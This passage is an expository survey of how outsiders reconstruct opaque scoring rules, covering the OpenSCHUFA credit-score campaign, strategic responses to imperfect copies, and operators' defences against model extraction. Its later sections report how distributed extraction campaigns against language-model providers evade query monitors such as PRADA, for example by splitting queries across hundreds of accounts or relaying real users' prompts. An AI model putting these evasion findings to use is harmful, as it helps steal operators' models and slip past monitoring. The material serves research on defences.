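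Explanations given in practice are often not the nearest counterfactuals. Aïvodji and colleagues give an example from the census data, in which a 33-year-old woman is told that she would have been classed as a high earner if she had a doctorate and a capital gain of $33,703 and worked one hour less per week. This counterfactual is far inside the favourable region, so it gives little information about where the region begins. When Dissanayake and Dutta used a method that generates realistic-looking cases, fidelity on the home-loan data was 82% after 200 queries, compared with 96% for nearest counterfactuals.

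A group that shares explanations can expose its members' private inputs. Oksuz and colleagues review attacks that reconstruct these inputs from a person's explanation report. Some reports list Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. If the model is a linear regression and the Shapley values are exact, an attacker can recover the inputs exactly, even if the person has blacked them out.

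### Pooling decisions: the OpenSCHUFA campaign

Many people get no explanation they could use in this way, but they can still pool their records, because equation solving needs varied cases and these can come from real applications. Three applicants whose finances differ enough could work out the lender's formula by sharing their incomes, debts and confidence scores.

The best-known attempt concerned SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, whose scores banks, phone companies and landlords consult. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). In early 2018, the nonprofits Open Knowledge Foundation Germany and AlgorithmWatch launched OpenSCHUFA to reverse-engineer the scoring. The project budgeted €22,000 for software and €11,000 for data analysis and publications, according to its crowdfunding page.

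Each donor asked SCHUFA for a free copy of her report, which arrived on paper several weeks later. She photographed the main table and uploaded it. Journalists used text-recognition software to turn the photographs into data. The campaign's instructions, in AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA*, also list voluntary questions for donors about age, gender, income, postcode, recent moves, lines of credit and missed payments.

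Most people who requested their report from SCHUFA did not go on to donate it. The Open Knowledge Foundation counted more than 30,000 requests and more than 3,000 donated reports. Patrick Stotz, a data journalist at Der Spiegel, told *Columbia Journalism Review* (*What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms*, 2019) that the campaign hadn't collected email addresses, in order to protect donors' anonymity, and so couldn't remind people to upload their reports when they arrived. He thought in retrospect that an optional reminder might have been better.

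Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published their analysis on 28 November 2018. It covered roughly 2,000 reports according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, although the title of Spiegel's article on its methods mentions 2,800 records. They found four things:

- SCHUFA gave some people poor scores although it held no negative information about them, such as a default.
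- For almost a quarter of the people, it held at most three pieces of business information, according to Köppen, in *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important*. Köppen headed the broadcaster's data team.
- Older people, women and people who had moved less often tended to score better. Young men often did worse.
- Several versions of the score were in use at once, and in one case versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10% for the same person.

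The last finding is the strongest because it compares each person with herself, so it doesn't depend on who donated. The other findings describe only the donors, and the editors stressed that the data was by no means representative. The Open Knowledge Foundation called the scoring "broken" because people without debts or defaults had bad scores, but this doesn't follow, since a score predicts future defaults and people with clean records can differ in how likely they are to default. Testing SCHUFA's predictions would have required data on who later failed to pay, which the donated reports didn't contain.

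### Why the formula stayed hidden

The campaign never recovered the formula. The Open Knowledge Foundation said it couldn't tell exactly how age, gender and moves affected the score, or whether SCHUFA used them separately or in combination. It blamed the small share of reports that came back and a change in the reports. It had planned to fill gaps in the sample by appealing to particular groups, but after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018, SCHUFA put much less information in its free reports. They no longer listed the scores under different versions, for instance, and the campaign couldn't use reports issued after that date.

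The number of reports can't be the whole explanation. The score that SCHUFA replaced in 2026 drew on about 250 data points, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. If the 2018 scores drew on a similar number and were a simple weighted sum of items printed in the report, about 251 sufficiently varied reports would have been enough to solve for the weights, and the campaign had ten times that many. The printed scores were also fairly precise, with two decimal places.

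More likely, the reports didn't list the features the scores used, so an outsider had to guess how SCHUFA derived them from accounts and dates. SCHUFA says its older industry scores assigned people to statistical groups with similar data, which need not involve a weighted sum. Each industry had its own score in several versions, so the campaign had to reconstruct many formulas from the same set of reports. A report with three entries also provides almost no evidence about the weights of the other features.

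### What SCHUFA has disclosed since

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026 and published how it works. The score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points for twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score, and *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that consumers can calculate it themselves.

| Criterion | Maximum points | What earns the maximum | What earns the minimum |
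|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | No defaults | Not given here |
| Inquiries and transactions for accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | None | Three or more |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | None or one | Four or more |
| Current instalment loans | 61 | None | Not given here |

The first and last rows come from the expatriate guide Expatica, and the middle rows from SCHUFA's pages on account inquiries and inquiries outside banking. A consumer can see how many points an action would take off her score before she takes it, a level of detail that the donated paper records had not provided. Someone with no earlier inquiries would lose 117 points by applying for three credit cards a month and a half apart, but three applications within 28 days would count as one.

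The new rules fit some of the 2018 findings. Time at the current address is now an explicit criterion, which matches the pattern for people who move often. According to the finance site Biallo, SCHUFA says that age, origin, gender and name don't enter the score. But the age of a person's oldest account does, and a 20-year-old can't have held one for 15 years, so young people may still score worse. SCHUFA also says that it now withholds a score when it has too little information, which would have affected some of the donors with three entries or fewer. None of this proves that the journalists read the old formula correctly, because the new formula is different.

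Publication hasn't settled the matter either. A parliamentary question in the Bundestag cites reports that the switch changed people's ratings, and vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, devoted its June 2026 report to complaints about the new score's transparency. An applicant who can calculate her score exactly still doesn't know what a bank will decide, because banks combine the score with other data.

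### Reading a rule from court and work records

Other outsiders have reconstructed only part of the rule. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Extraction papers often mention it, but usually only as a source of data. Aïvodji and colleagues had themselves trained the Florida network they copied, using records of 7,214 people, so their 93% result does not apply to the commercial score.

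Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) studied the real COMPAS model in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They had defendants' ages, criminal histories and scores, but lacked many of the questionnaire answers that COMPAS also uses. So they looked at the lowest scores at each age, assuming that nothing else had raised these people's scores. The lowest scores did not lie on a straight line when plotted against age, although the company had described the score as a linear formula.

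The same method works on the lender when outsiders know applicants' incomes and scores but not their debts. Debts can only lower the score, so the highest score at each income belongs to people with no debts, and those scores follow the line income − 2. The outsiders can therefore find the weight on income without seeing anyone's debts. At any income where everyone in the data has debts, though, the estimated line will be too low.

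Platform work offers far more records per person. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers in the UK. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers earned less, Uber kept a larger share, and both pay and the allocation of jobs became harder to predict. This is evidence of the rule's effect on these drivers, which may be all a union needs in a negotiation, but it isn't a copy of the rule that a driver could use to predict what the next trip will pay. Drivers' records don't show how many passengers and rival drivers were nearby, and the 258 volunteers may not resemble the rest of the workforce.

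### Checks for a group that pools its records

A group that collects donated reports should first ask who hasn't donated. Suppose 20% of young applicants and 20% of older ones have bad scores. Among 1,000 young applicants, a fifth of those with bad scores donate their reports, but only a twentieth of those with good scores do. That makes 40 donors of each kind, so half the young donors have bad scores. If older people donate at the same rate whatever their score, only 20% of older donors have bad scores. Age then appears to have a strong effect on scores when it has none. Comparing the donors with population statistics on age or income wouldn't reveal this, because the distortion depends on the scores. The group would need some donors who joined before they knew their scores.

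People whom the operator sent to manual review may also be missing, and if the operator reviews borderline cases this way, the gap will be at the decision boundary.

Hidden inputs are easier to detect. If two people have the same recorded features but different scores, either the rule uses something the group can't see, the scores come from different versions of the rule, or someone copied a figure wrongly. The group can search for such pairs before it fits any model. Exact matches will be rare when there are many features, but near matches with very different scores are also worth checking. Finding none is weak evidence that there are no hidden inputs, since a hidden feature may have the same value for everyone in the group, as with the applicants who had all lived at their address for five years.

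Because the operator may change its rule, every record needs a date and, where the operator prints one, a version number. The group should fit each version separately, even though this leaves less data for each fit. If the lender lowers its constant from −2 to −2.5, an applicant with an income of 4.2 and debts of 4 is approved before the change and refused after it. A copy fitted to both periods together will put the boundary between the two true ones and be wrong about both. OpenSCHUFA could see the problem only because the early reports listed several versions side by side.

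Finally, the group should hold some cases back, fit the copy to the rest, and measure its fidelity as the share of held-back decisions it predicts correctly. All of one person's records have to go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the copy can score well by matching her held-back records to the ones it was fitted to. The group should also compare the result with a baseline, because if the lender approves 85% of applicants, a copy that approves everyone has a fidelity of 85%. With 100 cases held back, a measured fidelity of 95% could easily mean a true fidelity of 91% or 99%.

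Test cases held back from the pool used to build the copy have the same gaps as the rest of the pool. Oksuz and colleagues warn that a copy can have high fidelity on ordinary test data and still miss whole branches of a tree, because nobody in the data reached them. Applicants can't submit evenly drawn test inputs as researchers do, but they can write down the copy's prediction for each new member before she applies, then record the lender's decision. This is slow, but it tests the copy against the lender's current rule and on people outside the original sample.

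## Using an imperfect copy to choose a response

An applicant who has a copy of the lender's rule still has to decide whether to change her finances, and by how much. The copy's fidelity is a poor guide to how well her choice will turn out. A copy can match the lender's decisions for 96% of applicants and still lead 40% of them to miss an approval they could have had.

### The cheapest approved point

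*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the decision as a game with two moves. The operator commits to a rule, and then each person, knowing the rule, may spend money or effort to change her features. The paper gave its name to the study of decision rules whose subjects respond in this way.

Let f(y) be 1 if the rule approves features y and −1 if it refuses them, and let c(x, y) be the cost of changing one's features from x to y. A person with features x chooses the y that maximises

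f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from refusal to approval raises f by 2, so approval is worth 2 in the same units as cost. Someone the rule already approves does nothing. Someone it refuses finds the lowest-cost approved point, moves there if the cost is below 2, and otherwise stays where she is.

The invented lender approves applicants with an income of 3 if their debts are at most 2, since 3 − 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0. Suppose that repaying 1 (a thousand) costs an applicant 0.5, counting whatever she has to go without, and that approval is worth 2 to her. With debts of 5, she gains by repaying 3 at a cost of 1.5. With debts of 7, she would have to repay 5 at a cost of 2.5, so she doesn't try. Repaying enough to be approved is worthwhile for anyone with debts above 2 and below 6.

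An operator can allow for these responses when it sets its rule. Suppose that, at this income, people who start with debts below 6 would repay a loan and the rest would default, and that people are willing to pay off up to 4 of debt to qualify. If the lender set its limit at 6, people with debts of up to 10 would pay them down to 6 and get loans too. With the limit at 2, it approves only the people who started below 6. The robust rule is the ideal limit of 6 lowered by the 4 that people are willing to spend.

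Hardt and colleagues show how to find such a rule when costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a move is the end point's value minus the starting point's value, or zero if that is negative. The operator then only needs to choose a threshold on one number. Their algorithm takes past cases with known outcomes, assumes for each candidate threshold that everyone within 2 of it will cross, and keeps the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. They tested the algorithm on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam, and calculated how spammers would respond. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and when the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong costs.

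Later methods drop some of these restrictions. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) train a model by calculating at each step how people would respond to it. Their method also works for some neural networks, and when the operator knows only roughly how hard it is for people to change their data. They can add a training term that favors models that leave refused people a feasible way to get approved, and they report large benefits to users with a small loss of accuracy.

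The model treats every change of features as gaming, because people are supposed to be classified by the features they started with. This fits one of Hardt and colleagues' examples, in which parents buy books nobody will read because a school's admissions rule counts the books at home. It fits debt repayment less well, since someone who has paid off her debts may really be a safer borrower.

### How an error of 4% grows to 40%

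Now suppose the applicants don't know the lender's rule and use a copy with a constant of −1.8 instead of −2. For an income of 3, the copy puts the debt limit at 2.4. If the applicants' debts are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the copy is wrong about the 4% of applicants whose debts are between 2 and 2.4.

| Starting debts | Share of applicants | Knowing the rule | Following the copy | Following the copy with a margin of 0.2 |
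|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 20% | No change, approval | No change, approval | No change, approval |
| 2 to 2.4 | 4% | Repay down to 2, approval | No change, refusal | Repay down to 2, approval |
| 2.4 to 6 | 36% | Repay down to 2, approval | Repay down to 2.4, refusal | Repay down to 2, approval |
| 6 to 6.4 | 4% | No change, refusal | Repay down to 2.4, refusal | No change, refusal |
| 6.4 to 10 | 36% | No change, refusal | No change, refusal | No change, refusal |

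The second and third rows together hold the 40% who lose an approval. Most of them started well outside the range where the copy is wrong. They end up inside it because the cheapest point the copy approves is always on its boundary, so everyone who follows the copy stops there. None of the 40% of applicants who repay something gets a loan, and they spend 1 on average, half of what an approval is worth.

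A safety margin fixes this. If the applicants aim for a score of at least 0.2 on the copy, they repay until their debts are 2, which happens to be the lender's real limit. Each repays an extra 0.4, at a cost of 0.2.

Applicants can't know in advance that 0.2 is the right margin. If the copy had been exact, the same margin would have sent them to debts of 1.6, and everyone who moved would have overpaid by 0.2. The 4% of applicants with debts between 1.6 and 2 would have paid for an approval they already had. Another 4%, with debts between 5.6 and 6, would have given up and lost an approval, because reaching 1.6 costs them at least 2. These losses are modest compared with the 40% loss that the margin guards against.

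A copy that is too strict by 0.2, with a constant of −2.2, has the same effect as that unnecessary margin. So with two copies of the same fidelity, 40% of applicants miss an approval if the copy is slightly too lenient, and 4% do if it is slightly too strict. Anyone judging a copy for this purpose should therefore look at the share of people who would get the decision they want after following it, which the usual fidelity figure doesn't measure.

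### When secrecy hurts the operator too

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, analyse this situation in general. Write f for the target model, g for the copy, and Δf(x) or Δg(x) for the features that a person ends up with when she starts at x and responds to f or to g. They define two sets:

disagreement set S = all x where f(x) ≠ g(x)

enlargement set E = all x where f(Δf(x)) ≠ f(Δg(x))

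In the example, S is the range of debts from 2 to 2.4 and E is the range from 2 to 6. Everyone in E would get approved if she knew the rule, but gets refused because she relies on the copy. The reverse can't happen, because a person who knows the rule always gets approved if she can.

The price of opacity is the operator's error rate when people respond to the copy minus its error rate when they know the rule. The lender set its limit at 2 because it expected good borrowers to reduce their debts to that level. If they know the rule, they do so, and the lender makes no mistakes. If they follow the copy and stop at 2.4, the lender turns away the good borrowers with debts between 2 and 6, who make up 40% of applicants, so the price of opacity is 40 percentage points.

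Secrecy is certain to hurt the operator if E contains more than twice as many people as the operator would misjudge under openness. Suppose a lender would misjudge 5% of applicants under openness, and E contains 40% of applicants. Under openness the lender would wrongly approve all the bad borrowers in E, so they make up at most 5% of applicants. The good borrowers in E therefore make up at least 35%. Under secrecy the lender correctly rejects the bad borrowers but loses the good ones, so its error rate rises by at least 30 percentage points.

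When the condition fails, secrecy can help. Suppose that only applicants who start with debts of at most 2 would repay, and that the lender sets its limit at 2 without considering how people will respond. If the lender publishes the limit, it lends to the 40% who pay their debts down to 2, and they default. If they rely on the faulty copy instead, they all stop just short of the limit and are refused, so the price of opacity is −40 points. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price in one of their simulations.

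Their theorem assumes that the operator expects people to respond to its real rule. If the operator knew how people build their copies, it could instead train against their responses to those copies. Ghalme and colleagues think this is less realistic, because the operator has kept itself from knowing what people believe.

### What the simulations found

In their first experiment, each person had one feature, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and deserved approval if it was above zero. People could raise it by up to 2. Each learned the operator's threshold from between 4 and 4,096 labelled examples. With very few examples, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points. It fell to about 30 points at around 100 examples and stayed there, although the copies made almost no errors after about 30 examples.

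More data doesn't remove the problem because people stop exactly at the copy's threshold, so whether the threshold is too high or too low matters more than how far off it is. The results of a related test were consistent with this, with a penalty of around 35 points about half the time and zero the other half. With two or more features, this all-or-nothing pattern largely disappeared, but the average penalty rose.

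The second experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American platform where individuals lend to each other, and six features that borrowers could plausibly change, such as the amount requested and their credit card use. The price of opacity was about 9 points when people had few examples and about 4 points when they had 4,096. With 128 examples, some simulated borrowers changed their features in seemingly arbitrary directions. With 1,024, most moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary.

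Borrowers lost more than the lender did. When borrowers had few examples, the lender refused roughly half of the creditworthy users it would have approved under full information. Its error rate rose less, because the shortage of examples also led it to refuse some users it would otherwise have approved by mistake.

Prosper had a social network, so Ghalme and colleagues could also let each user learn from the applications of her friends and their friends. Of the five users they describe, one had many connections, both approved and refused, and correctly concluded that she didn't need to change her application. Another would have got her loan with her original application, but nearly everyone she knew had been refused, so she changed it and the lender turned her down. A third could have got approved with little effort, but she had few connections, overestimated the effort needed and gave up.

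These cases are hand-picked, and the borrowers' changes are calculated rather than observed. "Creditworthy" here means that Prosper graded the request B or better, which is the platform's prediction and not a record of repayment.

### How large a margin to leave

Ghalme and colleagues also simulated cautious borrowers who went further than their copy required. In one version, borrowers spent up to an extra 1% of the most they would pay for approval, and in the other up to 10%. Closing most of the gap required both the larger margin and about 1,000 examples. The margin of 0.2 in the lender example is also 10% of the value of an approval, and it works there because only the copy's constant is wrong. If its weights were wrong, a borrower could go further in the wrong direction.

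An applicant who can put rough probabilities on the copy's errors can do better than pick a round number. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models people who have beliefs about which rule the operator uses and who maximise their chance of approval minus the cost of changing. For the lender's applicants, repaying another thousand costs 0.5 and approval is worth 2, so the repayment is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of approval by at least 25 percentage points.

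Suppose she believes that the debt limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.6 and 3.2 thousand. Within that range, each thousand she repays raises her chance of meeting the limit by about 62 percentage points, so if she repays anything, she should bring her debt down to 1.6 thousand. If she knows only that the limit is somewhere between 0 and 10 thousand, each thousand adds just 10 points, and she should keep her money. It therefore makes sense to leave a larger margin if the copy is somewhat unreliable, but not to act on it at all if it is very unreliable.

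Someone who can't risk a rejection may prefer a stricter approach. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume that people know only a set of possible rules and move only to a point that would be approved under all of them. If the set contains every constant from −2.2 to −1.8, that point is again at debts of 1.6. The applicant will be approved there as long as the real rule is in the set, but she may make a change she didn't need or give up on an approval that was within her reach.

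In their model, the operator chooses the set and announces it. For any given rule, a wider set either increases the effort needed to guarantee approval or leaves it unchanged. The operator doesn't always gain from the widest possible set, because vagueness also discourages good applicants. It gains only if most of the applicants who give up are bad ones. Cohen and colleagues similarly find that an operator can sometimes improve its accuracy by revealing just enough for qualified people to reach approval and too little for others to do so.

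### Trying the copy on a few real applications

One member of a group can test whether its copy is too lenient before the others rely on it. The test costs least when that person is just outside the estimated boundary. Suppose an applicant with debts of 2.5 repays 0.1, which costs her 0.05, and applies. The copy predicts approval, but the lender refuses her. If she repays more and is refused again at 2.2 but approved at 2, the group knows that the limit is between 2 and 2.2. Her repayments have cost 0.25 in total, whereas the people who were about to follow the copy would have spent an average of 1 each and been refused.

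The test has other drawbacks. Each application may count against her with a credit bureau, and the lender may send borderline cases to manual review instead of answering. Her result also applies only to people whose hidden features resemble hers.

Successful tests of the copy are weaker evidence than failed ones. If ten members follow the copy and all ten get loans, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The ten should be people who moved to the point the group recommends, because approvals of applicants far inside the boundary are almost no evidence of whether that point is safe.

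### Responding to a curved rule

If the decision boundary is straight and the difficulty of changing features is measured the same way for everyone, everyone should change the same features in the same proportions. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) points out that this does not hold when the boundary is curved. It also shows that an operator cannot achieve some boundaries in practice once people respond.

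The lender's bent rule adds an extra penalty for high debts. Repaying 1 raises the score as much as earning 0.5 more when debts are below the level where that penalty starts, and as much as earning 1 more when they are above it. A person with high debts who imitates a friend with low debts may therefore try to raise her income when repaying debt would have taken less effort.

Finding the approved point that takes the least effort to reach is also hard for a neural network, even with full access to the network. A formula gives the answer for a linear rule, but a common method for networks replaces the yes-or-no decision with the underlying score and changes the features step by step in whatever direction raises the score most for the effort required. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2025) reports two faults in this method. It moves some people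 further past the boundary than they need to go, because it still counts a higher score as a gain after approval, and it leaves others where they are although approval would be just worth the effort of moving.

Their alternative looks directly for the lowest-cost change that wins approval, with cost kept below 2. They compared the two methods on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset for predicting whether people will soon be in financial distress. For one type of network, the older method found a successful change for 27% of people and theirs found one for 80%. For a standard network, both found one for about 61%. So when an applicant's software finds no change within the cost limit, one may still exist. Both searches also checked their results against the real model, which someone working from a copy can't do.

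Operators have trouble with curved rules as well. The standard network correctly classified 74% of people who left their features alone and 50% of those who responded using the new method. Training it to expect such responses raised accuracy on the second group only to 54% and lowered accuracy on the first to 62%. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) reports a better training method, tested on linear models and one kind of network, and warns that robust models can wrongly refuse some people.

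### Groups with unequal information

So far every applicant has used the same copy. In practice, people learn from those around them, so two people with identical finances can end up with different copies.

Suppose everyone in one circle of friends has debts of 5 but a different income, while everyone in another has an income of 3 but different debts. The first circle can learn how income affects the score, and the second can learn how debts affect it. Now take an applicant in each circle with an income of 3 and debts of 5, which gives both a score of −1.5. Earning 1 more costs 1.5, and repaying 1 costs 0.5. The first applicant knows only how to get approved by earning more, which would cost 2.25, and gives up. The second repays 3 at a cost of 1.5 and gets the loan.

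Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, model groups that learn about a linear scoring rule from their peers. People in the model act only on what their group's data reveals about the rule. The researchers measure how differently two groups see the rule by subtracting the part visible to one from the part visible to the other and taking the length of the resulting vector. When the true rule has length 1 and changes take the same effort for both groups, the groups' improvements in real quality differ by at most this length.

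They then split two public datasets into groups that might plausibly form separate social circles:

| Dataset | Groups | Difference in improvement | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, Taiwan | Up to 25 years old, and older | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Credit card default, Taiwan | College or graduate school, and high school | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Income, US census | From Western countries, and from elsewhere | 0.66 | 0.89 |
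| Income, US census | High school or more, and less | 0.20 | 0.77 |

The groups are the researchers' guesses about who talks to whom, and in the table the limit is often far from the actual difference. Unequal information led groups to improve unequally but didn't by itself make any group worse off. In the researchers' model, a group's real quality could decline only if its costs also differed in kind from the other group's, for example because changing one feature also changed another. This could happen even when the operator had chosen the rule to help both groups as much as possible.

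Inaccurate information can also hurt the people who can most easily act on it. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) considers two groups that see a noisy version of the rule's weights, one of which can change its features more easily than the other. If people treat the noisy weights as exact, the group that can change more easily makes larger changes and so wastes more effort on features that hardly matter. In one of the paper's examples, with true weights of 1 and 0.5, that group's advantage disappears once the typical error in each weight reaches about 0.67, and with more noise it does worse than the other group.

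People who take account of the noise avoid the worst of this. They start from a prior guess about each weight and move only part of the way towards the noisy value. If the guess and the noisy value are equally uncertain, their estimate is halfway between the two. The gap between the groups then stays limited, and it is often smallest when the operator reveals some information but not everything. A person with a copy can do the same by making smaller changes to features whose weights were estimated from few cases.

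### When the rule moves

An applicant needs time to pay off a debt, and the lender may change its rule before she finishes. If it lowers the rule's constant from −2 to −2.5 in that time, the debt limit for an income of 3 drops from 2 to 1. The lender then refuses her if she has reduced her debt only to 2, and a margin of 0.2 would not have been enough.

The change may well be towards strictness, because operators respond to applicants too. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, simulate lenders and applicants who copy whatever has worked best for others like them. In the basic version, half of the applicants are creditworthy and moderate lenders can't detect faked applications. From every starting point they tried, all lenders became strict, creditworthy applicants had to spend money to look even better, and the others went on faking. Under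 the assumed profits and losses, moderate lenders could survive only if more than five-sixths of applicants were creditworthy.

The outcome was better when strict lenders told refused applicants how to qualify and could still detect faking. In most runs, the weaker applicants actually improved, though the creditworthy ones still bore extra costs. In other runs, lenders became lenient, faking increased, lenders became strict again, and the cycle repeated. The payoffs are invented, so the simulation can't show how quickly a real bank would react, but it gives applicants a reason to distrust a copy made during a lenient period.

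Keeping the current rule secret doesn't necessarily protect the operator, because people can respond to earlier ones. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules, much as students look at previous years' admission cutoffs. Each rule has a fraction γ of the weight of the next one. Secrecy can lead to about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as publishing the current rule, or ten times as many when γ is 0.9. In other circumstances, it can multiply mistakes by the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same features. The paper's upper limit is roughly the product of these two factors. These results are for the worst-case sequence of applicants, so the usual loss may be much smaller.

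An applicant can protect herself by choosing changes that benefit her even if the lender refuses her. Suppose she repays 2.6 of debts at a cost of 1.3 and is still refused. If lower interest payments return half of that cost, she loses 0.65. She would have lost the full 1.3 if she had spent it only on making her application look better. Moving money into a savings account is even safer because she can withdraw it later, whereas she can't reopen a closed credit account with its history intact.

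Real improvements also help with the next decision. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) model people who face a series of increasingly difficult and rewarding decisions, and look for sequences in which honest effort benefits people more than gaming in the long run. A borrower who wants a credit card now and a mortgage in five years faces a similar series. Paying off her debts may help with both, and it may still help with the mortgage if she did it because of a copy that was wrong about the card.

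## How operators try to prevent copying and gaming

An operator can make its answers less informative, watch for suspicious queries, make copying harder or easier to trace, or leave some cases undecided. Operators introduced most of these measures in response to competitors, but the measures also affect what a loan applicant can find out.

### Withholding and rounding scores

The simplest measure is to return less information. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a service can omit confidence scores and reject incomplete queries if honest customers need neither. This stops equation-solving attacks but not attacks that need only labels. Using labels alone, they still copied small neural networks with 99.2% fidelity on test inputs, with an average of 108,200 queries per network.

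Some customers need confidence scores, so operators can round them as a compromise. Suppose the invented lender rounds its scores to one decimal place. The three queries that revealed its formula now return 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 0.119, 0.269 and 0.076. Solving the equations gives a constant of about −2.2, a weight on income of about 1.35 and a weight on debts of 0, so the outsider wrongly concludes that debts don't matter.

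She can recover the missing weight with about twenty more queries. Holding income at 4, she searches for the debts at which the rounded score changes. It drops from 0.6 to 0.5 where the exact score passes 0.55, and from 0.5 to 0.4 where it passes 0.45. Those exact scores correspond to z = 0.2 and z = −0.2, and she finds them at debts of 3.6 and 4.4. Raising debts by 0.8 lowers z by 0.4, so the weight is −0.5.

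Rounding scores had mixed results in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments. On logistic regressions with several outcomes, rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. Rounding protected some decision trees more, because leaves with different exact scores became indistinguishable. For most of the trees, rounding to three or four decimals was enough to severely undermine path-finding.

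An applicant who gets only one answer can't recover the precision lost to rounding. If she sees a score of 0.4, her exact score could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45, a range equivalent to about 0.8 of debts, and she can't send twenty more applications to narrow it down.

### Adding noise

An operator can also falsify some answers at random. If the lender reverses one decision in ten, a single false answer can ruin a boundary search. But an outsider can send each query nine times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong less than once in a thousand times. A search of ten steps then takes 90 queries instead of ten and has about a 1% chance of failing. If the lender always gives the same answer to the same application, the outsider can vary the inputs slightly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove more generally that random changes to the answers increase the number of queries by only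 a logarithmic factor.

This kind of noise gives a tenth of the lender's applicants the wrong decision. A lender could hardly accept that for real loans, so the noise is better suited to paid prediction services.

Differential privacy, a standard way of adding noise to hide individual training records, doesn't solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model reveals nothing about anyone's records, but an outsider can still recover its weights by solving equations.

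Some defences add noise only to the answers given to clients who look suspicious. *QUEEN* (2024) describes a system that keeps a running total of how sensitive each client's queries are. Once the total passes a threshold, the system alters its answers to push a copy's training in the wrong direction, which also makes the answers somewhat less accurate. This spares ordinary users only if the operator can tell them from copiers. According to *MISLEADER* (2025), defences that rely on attackers sending odd-looking queries are much less effective under realistic conditions.

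### Watching for unusual queries

Many detectors examine each client separately. PRADA, one of the best known, checks whether the gaps between a client's successive queries follow the bell-shaped pattern expected of ordinary use. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) tested an attack by more than one client, using 2,500 queries against a classifier of handwritten digits.

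| Attack | How PRADA monitored it | Alarms that were correct | Attack queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client | Separately | 100% | 46.2% |
| 400 clients | Separately | None | 0% |
| 400 clients | All together | 100% | 83.1% |
| 400 clients, with 99% ordinary traffic mixed in | All together | 1.0% | 99.3% |

In the second test, no client sent enough queries for PRADA's statistical check to start. Monitoring all clients together gave the check enough queries, but the result in the last row is no better than flagging every query, because only one query in a hundred belonged to the attack.

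Newer monitors look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, developed several such monitors on about a million real chat messages and tested them on 17 later weeks. They caught campaigns that drew their prompts from a mathematics dataset in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When half of each account's prompts were natural, the best monitor still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, but two others missed it every time.

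These monitors detect coordination, but honest users coordinate too. Students work on the same homework, and companies send similar prompts from several accounts. If an honest group behaves exactly like a campaign, no monitor can tell them apart by their queries. Khilar concludes that the monitor's chance of catching the campaign is at most the accepted false-alarm rate divided by the chance that such an honest group appears. If such a group appears in 5% of weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 20% of the time. For this reason, a campaign that passes on real customers' requests may be impossible to detect.

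The favourable results also depend on large campaigns, whose accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored. At 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low, and a large provider would often face much smaller shares than that. Campaigns that escaped every monitor were less effective, though, giving a small student model at most 42% of the improvement that a detectable campaign gave it. This result comes from one student model and one mathematics test.

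Detection also depends on how the copier chooses questions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested ten defences against attacks on language models. Two of their three detectors recognized an attack that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups, but an attack that took its questions from a fixed pool looked largely like ordinary traffic.

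Better statistics can't remove the problem entirely. If a reasonably small decision tree could reproduce the target model, no efficient monitor that judges clients by the pattern of their queries can stop every copier while letting honest clients use the model freely. This result rests on a cryptographic assumption, known as learning parity with noise, that nobody can efficiently recover a certain kind of hidden rule from answers that are sometimes wrong. The proof constructs queries that look innocent to an observer but still let their sender learn the model. A monitor may still catch the copiers who exist today.

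### Raising the price of queries

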